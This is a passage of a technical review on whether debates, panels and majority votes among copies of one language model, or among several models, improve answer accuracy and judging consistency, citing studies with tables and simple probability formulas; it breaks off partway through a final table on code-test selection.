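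A stricter test of conformity found no sign that larger models conform more. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, including both of these Qwen models. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly alone, then showed it the same wrong answer from seven scripted peers. On average, the models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when they could reason first. Size had no significant effect without reasoning, but larger models conformed less when they could reason.

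### Debate with three and five copies

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, had teams of three copies of one model answer questions, then revise their answers over two rounds of debate. They used 100 questions from each of three sets and repeated the test with five random seeds. The table compares a vote on the first answers with a vote after debate.

| Model | Common sense | MMLU | School mathematics |
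|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |

GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three, changed by less than a point on every set. The two weaker models lost between 3 and 9 points in five of their six tests, which is the opposite of the 2023 pattern. Many of these losses could be due to chance, but they occurred even though debate had the advantage of nine answers against three.

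Wynn and colleagues found that models switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse across all their teams, including some that mixed different models. A copy was most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it. A prompt promising the models a reward for being correct did not reduce these harmful switches and in many cases increased them.

Wynn and colleagues did not include a control in which models revised alone. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) included one for five copies of GPT-4o. The copies disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 questions even at temperature 0, so this setting doesn't guarantee identical answers. Each copy then answered nearly all of the disputed questions again under three conditions, starting each time from its own first answer.

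| Second answer given after seeing | Answers changed | Accuracy of copies, disputed questions | Accuracy of vote, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from peers | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| Peers' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

The copies started at 36.9% on the disputed questions, and a vote on their first answers scored 76.22% overall. Solo revision accounted for more than half of the copies' individual improvement and all of the improvement in the vote. Compared with solo revision, full debate corrected 107 votes, made 107 others wrong and used 57% more tokens. The 95% interval for the difference in vote accuracy extends 0.59 points either side of zero, so a benefit of even one point is unlikely in this setting.

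### Two copies have no majority

As in these teams, each copy in a pair can be misled by the other's text, and each gets a second look at the question whether or not that text is useful. The gains from solo revision in larger teams therefore add to the doubt about whether GPT-3.5's 2023 gain came from the exchange.

The majority strongly influences copies in larger teams, but a pair has no majority. Hao and colleagues looked at right answers that copies had kept when revising alone. After reading four peers' reasoning, the copies abandoned 96% of these answers if no peer shared them, 25% if two did and 6.5% if three did. A larger team can also outvote one copy's mistake. In a pair, if the copy with the right answer changes it and the other copy doesn't, both end up with the wrong answer.

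Suppose that two judges disagree and that each decides once whether to switch, without knowing what the other will do. The wrong one switches with probability w and the right one with probability r. If both switch or neither does, they still disagree and a coin toss settles the matter. The pair then ends with the right verdict with probability

½ + (w − r)/2.

If w is 60% and r is 40%, discussion settles 60% of disputes correctly. If w and r are equal, discussion does no better than a coin flip, however often the copies switch. Conformity alone therefore doesn't make a pair less accurate. Discussion helps only if the wrong copy switches more often than the right one.

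Evidence is mixed on whether peers correct a model more often than they mislead it. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that unanimously wrong peers increase switches to wrong answers much more than unanimously right peers increase switches to right ones. Hao and colleagues found a modest difference in the other direction. They compared copies whose first answers had similar support from peers, and counted wrong copies only if at least one peer was right. The wrong copies switched to the right answer 40.4% of the time, and the right copies switched to a wrong one 32.1% of the time. If a pair behaved the same way, it would settle about 54% of disputes correctly. With disputes on 30% of questions, that would raise its accuracy by little more than one percentage point.

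A peer can be persuasive without a majority behind it. Hao and colleagues tested this on 500 cases chosen from questions where copies had been easy to mislead. They presented the right answer as the copy's own and had one peer give a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when the peer gave no reasons and 87% of the time when it gave a plausible argument. The rates for a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were 20% and 37%. Rates would be lower on ordinary questions, but the difference between the two conditions shows that a bad argument can persuade. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) likewise found that a peer's reasoning has more influence than its answer alone.

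How the prompt presents the two answers can also decide a one-against-one dispute. *Who Convinced Whom?* reports that models give the same text different weight depending on whether the prompt attributes it to them or to another agent. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) proposes removing these labels so that a copy has no reason to favour an answer because of who gave it. Hiding a model's earlier answer altogether, however, can make the model much more likely to follow its peers. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), a small Qwen model adopted its peers' unanimous wrong answer on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't. The 2023 prompt showed both reviews to each copy, which may have helped the copies keep their verdicts.

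Recent models may change their positions too rarely for discussion to matter much. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had pairs of copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra discuss 50 opinion questions. With no instruction about tone, 87% of replies expressed strong agreement with the other copy. When the prompt told the copies to test each other's positions, this fell to 17%, but most of the other replies still leaned towards agreement. The copies switched to a different option in only 4.1% of all sampled turns. These questions have no right answers, so copies might switch more often when one can point out the other's mistake.

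## Copies of one model as a panel of judges

Most of the experiments with teams of copies used problems with a known right answer. On open-ended questions, a second judge could point out a fault that the first overlooked, but nothing in the task shows which judge is right.

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early panel for such questions. Its members were copies of one OpenAI model, either ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) or GPT-4, each with its own role, such as critic, scientist or member of the general public. The main test used the 80 open-ended questions on which Li and colleagues had compared discussion with voting. Two copies spoke in turn, twice each, and scored both candidate answers from 1 to 10. The program averaged their scores and checked whether most of the three human annotators had also chosen the higher-scoring answer.

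| Model | One judge | Separate judges, scores averaged | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53.7% | 55.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4 | 60.8% | 61.5% | 63.8% |

The separate judges had different roles but never read one another's comments, which makes them nearly an equal-budget control. Discussion cost 24% more than separate judging with ChatGPT and 41% more with GPT-4. This is therefore a better result for discussion than most, but the gains over separate judging were small, at about four of the 80 questions for ChatGPT and two for GPT-4. A score near 60% on 80 questions has a standard error of 5.5 points.

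The gain disappeared when both copies had the same role. Two ChatGPT copies, each introduced only as an annotator, scored 53.8%, the same as a single judge in that test. They ran at temperature 0, so they had less variety than the hot and cool variants of 2023. The different roles probably helped for some reason other than added expertise, because some of them suited another task. The news author, for example, was told to look for consistency with the original article, but these questions had no article. Further turns of discussion produced no upward trend.

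ChatGPT gained more than GPT-4, as in 2023, but with other models and tasks the weaker model did not always gain more. Llama2-7B, the weakest model, rose only from 37.5% to 40.0%, while Vicuna-7B rose from 45.0% to 52.3%. When the panels rated replies in conversations, GPT-4's average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.658 to 0.684, and ChatGPT's only from 0.544 to 0.552.

### Three copies check claims against evidence

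*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested a panel on a task with a clearer standard, deciding whether a text supports a claim. Three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Chat read the same claim and text in different roles. The skeptic looked for contradictions and gaps, the advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and the domain expert checked names, quantities and other details. Each gave a verdict alone, then read the others' arguments and could revise its verdict. Two matching verdicts decided the outcome, and the skeptic could impose a rejection only if no two matched.

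The test covered 1,950 examples from six sets, each with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Ji ran every example in all six speaking orders and compared the panel with a single judge, GPT-5 mini.

| Set | Single judge | Panel | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC: Wikipedia claims with small edits | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 (4.5 to 12.4) |
| Composed: four claims joined together | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 (0.8 to 3.5) |
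| RAGTruth: answers based on retrieved texts | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 (−0.2 to 4.2) |
| HaluEval: answers to questions | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 (−1.9 to 2.9) |
| WiCE: detailed Wikipedia claims | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| SciFact: scientific claims | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 (−6.9 to −2.0) |

Ji acknowledges that these differences can't show what discussion contributed, because the single judge was a different model. The panel's advantage also depends heavily on which single judge it is compared with. On VitaminC, a reasoning model working alone scored 90.9%, well above the panel. Ji reports that using this model as the reference changes the panel's advantage from +8.5 to −1.3 points. The −1.3 figure doesn't match the panel score in the table, so the panel itself probably changed too.

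One of the two reliable gains, on the Composed set, also means little. A claim in that set counts as supported only if all four of its parts are supported. GPT-5 mini accepted 0.2% of the supported claims and the panel accepted 3.8%. Both rejected almost every claim, and a judge that does this scores about 50% when half the claims are unsupported.

One result does compare GPT-5.5 panels with each other on WiCE. Agents that could read the previous round scored 83.6%, and those that couldn't scored 78.8%. This favours the exchange, but Ji gives no uncertainty interval for the difference, and hiding the previous round probably also hid each agent's own first argument.

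The second round contained little new material. Ji converted the arguments into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how far each second-round argument was from everything said in the first. The median distance was 0.068, where 0 means no difference. A small distance doesn't rule out a useful correction, which could be as short as one number. But arguments with more new material were somewhat less likely to be right. The agents' confidence after discussion correlated at 0.69 with their confidence before it, and at only 0.10 with whether they were right.

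Speaking order affected the panel's accuracy more than temperature did. Panels tended to reject claims when the skeptic spoke first and to accept them when the advocate did. On SciFact, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending on the order, and even the best order only matched the single judge.

Ji measured shared errors with a coefficient named φ, which is 1 if two agents always make mistakes on the same examples and 0 if their mistakes are independent. If each agent is wrong on a share e of examples, both are wrong on

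e² + φe(1 − e).

Over all six sets, φ between the advocate's and the domain expert's errors was 0.86. If each were wrong 20% of the time, each would share 89% of the other's mistakes. The skeptic was more independent on some sets. On WiCE, its φ with the advocate was 0.29, so at the same error rate the advocate would share 43% of its mistakes. But the advocate and the domain expert could outvote the skeptic, and they usually made the same mistakes. Ji didn't test a panel of different models, so we can't rule out that some of these shared errors come from examples that any model would find difficult.

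Rewriting the role prompts did not fix most of the panel's errors. Ji tried seven sets of rewritten prompts on 120 new examples. The best set raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%, entirely by giving correct verdicts on seven examples where the original panel had abstained. The gain was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of sets tried. The panel's other 49 errors remained with every set of prompts, and in 40 of them the panel rejected a claim that the text supported.

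### Verdicts that change when the answers swap places

Chan et al. and Ji measured how often a panel's verdicts matched human labels. Discussion could improve agreement with people, consistency or bias without improving the other two. A judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict whichever answer comes first, even when that verdict is wrong. One that always picks the first answer reverses its verdict whenever the answers are swapped, and is right about half the time. A coin toss is also right half the time, but its verdict changes on only half the pairs when they are swapped, and it favours neither position.

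*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* measures a judge's consistency without human labels. For each of 650 questions, the judge compares all 15 pairs of six answers, in both orders. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all come from one model and are similar in quality.

Let y(i, j) be 1 if the judge prefers answer i when i comes first, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 if it declares a tie. A consistent judge gives y(i, j) = −y(j, i). The reversal rate, which the paper calls intra-pair instability, is the share of pairs that break this rule. The paper also counts contradictions, the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in both orders has no reversals, but two of its verdicts must change.

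Such circular preferences are a small part of the problem. Each reversed pair needs at least one change, so the number of contradictions per question is at least 15 times the reversal rate. GPT-5 Chat reversed 43.6% of its verdicts on the hard set, which accounts for 6.5 of the 6.7 contradictions it averaged per question.

The researchers then ran ChatEval debates among copies of a Qwen3 model in the roles of critic, psychologist and scientist. The table gives reversal rates, so lower numbers are better.

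| Model and set | One judge, verdict only | One judge, explanation first | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easy | 12.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, hard | 38.6% | 38.8% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, easy | 18.0% | 16.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, hard | 64.9% | 41.3% | 51.8% |

On both sets, both models were less consistent in debate than as a single judge that explains its verdicts. On the hard set, Qwen3-30B reversed 51.8% of its verdicts in debate and 41.3% as a single judge with explanations. The paper reports that debate made Qwen3-30B more consistent on this set, but it compares debate with a baseline reversal rate of 64.9%, and that baseline has the same scores as a judge that gives a verdict without explaining it. The debaters explained their verdicts, so a judge that also explains is a fairer comparison. Using one round, different roles or simultaneous speaking didn't make debate as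 consistent as a single judge.

One transcript shows how a mistake can spread through a panel of copies. The question was about tektites, glassy objects that form in meteorite impacts. The first copy to speak confidently but wrongly denied that the Chicxulub impact had produced any, and rejected the better answer for saying it had. The other two copies accepted this and added reasons of their own, one about clarity and one about scientific detail. In the second round, all three repeated the verdict.

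Panels of different models did slightly better than their best member. Three strong models that judged separately and combined their verdicts had a reversal rate of 24.5% on the hard set, compared with 25.0% for the best of the three. For three weaker models, the rates were 40.0% and 41.5%. The study did not test a panel of copies of one model judging separately, so it can't show whether the small gain came from mixing models or from combining verdicts. The results do suggest that debate, rather than having several judges, caused the loss of consistency.

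Another method uses only one judge, which first writes a list of criteria for the question and then applies the same list to every pair of answers. This reduced the reversal rate by 16.1% and the number of contradictions by 11.0%. The researchers argue that a judge without fixed criteria changes its standards from one pair to the next. But if the criteria are wrong, the judge would make the same mistakes more consistently.

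Consistency is still useful evidence about accuracy. If a judge gives contradictory verdicts on a pair, at least one verdict is wrong. Among thirteen models, those with lower reversal rates also tended to make fewer errors on questions with human labels, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But this compares different models, and the paper doesn't report whether debate changed the accuracy of the Qwen3 judges.

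### Random changes and a preference for the first answer

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that debate made judges less consistent. A judge model gave a verdict, a critic challenged it, and the judge could then revise it. In the runs where the critic was a copy of the judge, four models judged 480 pairs of answers. Working alone, the models changed 18% to 23% of their verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. After one exchange with the critic they changed 23% to 33%, and after three exchanges 27% to 35%. The rate for DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest models in the study, rose from 18% to 28%.

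Ma and colleagues describe this as amplified bias, but the judges may just have become less stable. The researchers encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which would change verdicts whatever the order of the answers. GPT-4o-mini's consistency fell by 8 to 13 points after one exchange with its copy, whether the researchers swapped the answers, lengthened one of them, claimed that most people preferred one, or told the models to reason first. A general loss of stability would explain all four results. The researchers could have separated instability from bias by running the same debate twice with nothing changed.

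Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how reversal rates can sometimes distinguish random changes from a preference for a position. Suppose that a judge has a favourite answer and picks it with probability p each time, regardless of order. It reverses its verdict if it picks the favourite once and the other answer once, which has probability

2p(1 − p).

This is never more than 50%. Now suppose that the judge ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability q. Its verdict reverses if it picks the first answer both times or the second answer both times, which has probability

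q² + (1 − q)².

This is never less than 50%. A reversal rate above 50% is therefore a sign that the judge favours a position.

Awuni and colleagues collected 9,312 verdicts from four families of open models, with no discussion between judges. Gemma 2 reversed 78.8% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped order, which fits a judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time. Yi 1.5 reversed 53.4%, Llama 3.1 47.3% and Qwen 2.5 42.1%. When ties are rare, as they were in this study, random changes alone can reverse at most 50% of verdicts, so they could explain the rates for Llama and Qwen. In the Qwen3 debates, frequent ties could push the reversal rate above 50% without any preference for a position.

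Two copies that both favour the first answer will tend to agree when they see the answers in the same order, which makes the bias hard for them to notice. If each picks the first answer 88% of the time, they agree on 79% of pairs when they see the same order, but on only 21% when they see opposite orders. In the 2023 experiment, both copies saw the same order. Showing them opposite orders would make the bias visible as disagreement, although the copies would still have to work out which answer is better.

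Debate doesn't always make a judge less consistent. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini debate a critic that they had modified so that the order of the answers didn't affect it. After three exchanges, GPT-4o-mini's reversal rate was 17%, compared with 21% when it judged alone. The critic was based on a different, older model, so an ordinary copy of GPT-4o-mini might not bring the same improvement.

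The table shows which of the three properties each study measured.

| Study | Agreement with human labels | Consistency after a swap | Preference for a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Higher for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Not measured | Smaller for GPT-3.5 |
| Chan and colleagues | Higher with different roles, unchanged with identical ones | Not reported | Averaged out by using both orders |
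| Ji | Mixed, compared with a different model | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | Not reported for debate | Lower after debate | Not separated from random changes |
| Ma and colleagues | Not reported | Lower after debate | Not separated from random changes |
| Awuni and colleagues | 57.1%, without discussion | 55.4% of verdicts reversed, without discussion | First answer chosen 78% of the time |

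These results are compatible. Suppose a judge reverses 20% of its verdicts when the two answers are swapped, and in each of those cases picks whichever answer comes first. After a discussion it reverses 30%, picking the first answer both times in half of these cases and the second answer both times in the other half. It has become less consistent but no longer favours a position. The same may have happened to GPT-3.5 in 2023. Averaging the two orders, as Chan and colleagues did, removes a pure preference for a position. It also tends to turn reversed verdicts into ties or near-ties, so a judge can score well after averaging even if its verdicts are unstable.

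Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct for preferences about their content. Awuni and colleagues found that judges from each model family gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same answers. The judges also predicted text from their own family more easily, and this familiarity was associated with much of the extra support. A copy of a judge shares this preference, which a discussion partner from another family may not have.

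## How far many samples of one model can go

Unlike copies in a debate, independent samples can't mislead one another. But they come from one model, so they share its preferences and mistakes. How much a larger vote can help depends on how those mistakes are distributed across the questions.

### Where a vote settles

Suppose that a model picks the right one of two verdicts with probability q. Three independent samples give a right majority if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

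q³ + 3q²(1 − q).

For q = 0.6 this is 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%, and for q = 0.4 it is 35.2%. Voting makes the answer the model already favours more likely to be chosen. The table shows the effect of larger votes for three imaginary models.

| Model | 1 sample | 3 | 5 | 9 | 25 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time on every question | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% | 84.6% | 98% |
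| Always right on 75 questions in 100, always wrong on 25 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Right 80% of the time on half the questions, 40% on the rest | 60% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 62.3% | 57.7% | 51% |

As votes are added, the first model's accuracy rises towards 100%, while the second's stays the same because its samples all give the same verdict. The third model starts with the same average accuracy as the first, but its accuracy peaks at five samples and then falls towards 50%, because with more votes the majority is more likely to be wrong on the harder half of the questions. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) credits work from 2024 with showing that a mixture of easy and hard questions can produce this reversal.

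When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread over several answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, use the term "modal ceiling" for the share of questions on which a model's most common answer is right. They analysed 256 attempts by a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but its most common answer was right on 45%. The vote reached that level after about 64 samples and hardly changed afterwards. A pairwise judge has only one wrong verdict to choose, so its wrong votes can't be split and the right verdict needs more than half the votes to win.

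Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting lowers accuracy, using 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9%, and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%. Yet it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The average still rose because the gains on other questions were larger. A question the model gets right 10% of the time can lose only 10 points, while one it gets right 40% of the time can gain 60 if the mistakes are split among the wrong options.

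Voting only on the questions where it works would help, but Bahuguna found no usable way to identify them. When the samples agreed most strongly, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time, and Llama's 28.6%. A rule that accepted the answer if at least six of the first eight samples agreed, and otherwise voted over all 64, used fewer samples but barely changed accuracy.

### Producing a right answer and picking it out

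Coverage behaves quite differently from the vote. If a model is right on a question with probability q, at least one of n samples is right with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A model that is right 5% of the time has a 96% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 64 samples. But the vote will almost certainly choose a wrong answer if that answer is much more common. In Bay and Yearick's data, the 256 attempts included a right answer for 88% of the problems, but the vote was right on only 45%. On school mathematics, 10,000 attempts by Llama-3-8B included a right answer for every problem, and the vote was right on 87%, compared with 77% for a single attempt.

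These are small, older models, but stronger ones also produce right answers that a vote fails to return. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, entered gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with 117 billion parameters, in a competition with 50 olympiad-level problems. The model could write and run Python code in each attempt. A vote over eight attempts solved 39.3 problems on average across 21 runs. In tests by the competition's hosts, 20 attempts produced at least one right answer for about 45.5 problems, and 100 attempts did so for about 49. The gap of about six problems between the vote and the 20 attempts overstates how many right answers the vote discarded, because part of it comes from the extra attempts.

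A fixed amount of computing time also limits the number of useful samples. When Nitarach ran the smaller gpt-oss-20b under the same five-hour limit, eight attempts per problem solved 31 problems on average, but a single run with 32 attempts solved 26. Each attempt in the 32-attempt run had less time, and its chance of being right fell from 61% to 52%.

Choosing the right answer can become harder as the number of samples grows. On a set of geometry problems in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), the gap between coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) and the accuracy of the selected answer grew from 22 points with eight samples to 31 points with sixteen.

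Generating more varied candidates doesn't solve the problem either. In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026), Google's Gemini Flash had to predict particular people's positions. When prompted to list several different possibilities with probabilities, it included the correct one in 73.2% of cases but then picked it in only 34.8% of those, not much better than choosing at random among the four or so options listed. With another method, which chose the candidate most consistent with the others, the correct position was among the candidates in only 33.8% of cases but was picked in 81% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall accuracy of about 25% for the first method and 27% for the second.

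*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a general reason for this. Drawing more samples makes a good candidate more likely to appear, but even an unlimited number won't help identify it without information that distinguishes good candidates from bad ones. That information can come from running code, checking a proof, or asking a reviewer that knows something relevant. The model itself could be such a reviewer if it were better at recognising right answers than at producing them.

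### Judging one's own answers

In 2024, the evidence was that models could not reliably pick the best of their own answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had 14 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, write several answers to each question and then choose the best. The questions tested mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. In 54 of 56 comparisons, the model's choice was not significantly better than a random pick from the same answers. One of the two exceptions was Llama-2-70B on general knowledge, where choosing raised accuracy from 53.2% to 56.4%.

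In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the research of that period and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone let models correct themselves in general tasks. They did find exceptions, such as tasks in which a model can break its response into parts and check each separately. Correction also worked when reliable feedback came from outside the model or when researchers had trained the model for it on a large scale.

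*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ability in newer models. Three small models (4 to 12 billion parameters) each wrote four solutions to each mathematics problem. If the solutions gave different answers, a checker read one solution for each distinct answer, without seeing how many votes it had, and judged which were sound. If the checker found none sound, the program kept the majority's answer.

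The table shows the change in accuracy from a plain vote over the four samples. In the first two rows, the checker had to quote the facts that each solution relied on and test them one by one. In the last row, it could reason freely. The hardest set, JEEBench, comes from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| Checker | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the solutions | −3.3 points | −2.3 | −2.2 |
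| gpt-oss-120b, same instructions | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, free reasoning | +5.6 | +9.6 | +12.7 |

The loss on JEEBench could be due to chance, but the other two are significant. On school mathematics, self-checking corrected 18 wrong majority answers but made 57 right ones wrong. In one problem, a girl earned $4 for each time she mowed a lawn after the first four times. The model quoted this condition correctly while checking, then approved a solution that counted $4 for every mowing. It presumably misread the condition the same way when it wrote the solution.

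Agrawal and colleagues explain the losses with a likelihood ratio, which is the share of right answers a checker accepts divided by the share of wrong answers it accepts. A checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has a ratio of 1.6. The small models had this ratio on school mathematics, while gpt-oss-120b had a ratio of 47.5.

The required ratio depends on the vote. In the researchers' trial data, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, or odds of about 3.5 to 1. An answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time, or odds of about 0.11 to 1. The first odds are about 32 times the second, so choosing the single-vote answer over the majority answer takes evidence with a ratio of about 32. Self-checking falls far short of that, so a rule that lets it overturn clear majorities will do more harm than good.

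When two judges disagree, a check can help with a much lower ratio. Neither verdict has more votes, so any ratio above 1 is better than choosing at random. If a copy's check had a ratio of 1.6 and it accepted one of the two verdicts, that verdict would be right 1.6/2.6 = 62% of the time. Self-checking could therefore help a pair settle a disagreement and still make a vote over several samples less accurate. The 1.6 comes from small models doing mathematics, though, and a judge comparing long answers may have a different ratio.

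Other tests of self-judgement also gave mixed results. Agrawal and colleagues asked each model to pick the most consistent of its four samples, with repeated answers left in view, and the results never differed significantly from those of a plain vote. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), models used self-checks to decide which questions to leave unanswered. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered the 80% of school science questions it was surest of. Its error rate was 27.1% when it chose those questions by self-checks and 36.9% when it chose them by the average probability of its tokens. On a test of truthfulness, self-checks made two of the other models worse.

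The probability a model gives to its final answer doesn't identify the right sample either. Bahuguna found that Qwen gave higher probabilities to right answers across the whole set of questions, but not among samples for the same question. Its confidence showed which questions were easier, which doesn't help a vote choose between answers to the same question.

Whoever reads the record of a debate faces the same problem. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared a vote over five samples with a debate in which three copies write six answers in total. Across seven sets of text questions, debate averaged 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than the vote with four of the five models, and 0.2 points lower with the fifth. Debate did slightly better here than in most equal-budget comparisons. But the researchers also found that the models that combined the answers at the end of a debate often missed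 valid reasoning already in the record.

### What a correlated sample is worth

The formula that Liu and colleagues used for copies in a debate comes from survey research. If n observations have an average correlation of r, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, so observations with a correlation of 0.5 can never be worth more than two independent ones, however many there are.

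The formula applies most directly when a program averages numbers. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models about quantities that one can only estimate, and collected 2.5 million answers. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1. When one model estimated the same quantity twice, the two errors had a correlation of about 0.91. Thirty copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimators, and averaging them reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. If the errors on each question had been independent and equally likely to go either way, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

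All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Averaging can't correct this pattern, although it explained only about a sixth of the error that the copies shared. After three rounds of discussion, the estimates within a team were 93% less spread out, but the shared error was almost unchanged. Copies that revised alone improved by at least the same small amount.

Repeated judgements are also highly correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models decide whether a response agreed with a reference answer, ten times per item at a temperature of 0.7. On a balanced set of 150 items, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

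These figures describe how precisely repeated judgements measure a rate, such as a model's overall accuracy, and don't directly predict the result of a vote. Bay and Yearick found a correlation of 0.40 between attempts at the same mathematics problem, almost all of it because some problems are easier than others. Once they allowed for difficulty, the correlation was about 0.0007. Separate attempts at one problem are therefore nearly independent, like repeated tosses of one biased coin. The result of a vote depends on whether the model tends to get that problem right or wrong.

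The number of effective votes can be a misleading guide to how much voting helps, as two imaginary models show. One is always right on half the questions and right 60% of the time on each of the rest. Its samples have a correlation of 0.25, so they can never be worth more than four independent votes, yet voting raises its accuracy from 80% towards 100%. The other is the third model in the first table. Its samples have a correlation of 0.17 and can be worth up to six independent votes, but a large vote reduces its accuracy from 60% to nearly 50%.

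A very high correlation means that a judge gives the same verdict on most questions every time, so a vote can change few of them. But judges vary in how consistent they are, and in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, eight calls to one judge were well worth combining.

### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether judges from different companies make different mistakes, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common human label counted as correct.

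Kohli recorded which items each of the nine judges got wrong and computed φ, the coefficient that Ji used for shared errors, for all 36 pairs of judges. The average was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would not raise this above about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where each judge kept its own error rates but voted independently, the majority was right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but the expected number would be less than one if they voted independently. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

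Some of these errors might reflect unclear sentences or disputable labels. Kohli checked this on the items where at least 80% of the people agreed, and the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Three further sets of 1,000 items gave similar results. In one of them, RewardBench, the judge chooses the better of two responses, as in the 2023 experiment. There the panel had 1.99 effective votes and scored 92.7%, while its best member scored 95.5%. Without labelled examples, one can't know in advance which judge is best, so a panel may still be safer than picking a judge at random.

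Changing how the judges worked made little difference. The average correlation was 0.391 at temperature 0 and 0.393 at 0.5. When the judges reasoned step by step, the correlation rose to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Judges from the same family had only slightly more similar errors than judges from different families. Other models also make many of the errors that copies of one model share.

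Fortuna and Bertalanič reached a similar conclusion about numerical estimates. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies, but none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the best model.

### What can raise the limit

A vote can't do better than the model's most common answer to each question. Improving on that requires either identifying correct answers that are in the minority or changing which answer is most common.

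Running code can do the first, because it tests a candidate instead of asking for another opinion. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) shows how much a program can recover from 500 attempts at each coding task by running model-written tests. The table compares the accuracy of the programs selected by CodeT, an established method, with the best accuracy any method could reach using the same test results, and with coverage.

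| Task set | Selected program | Best possible with these tests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 88.5% | 93.9% |
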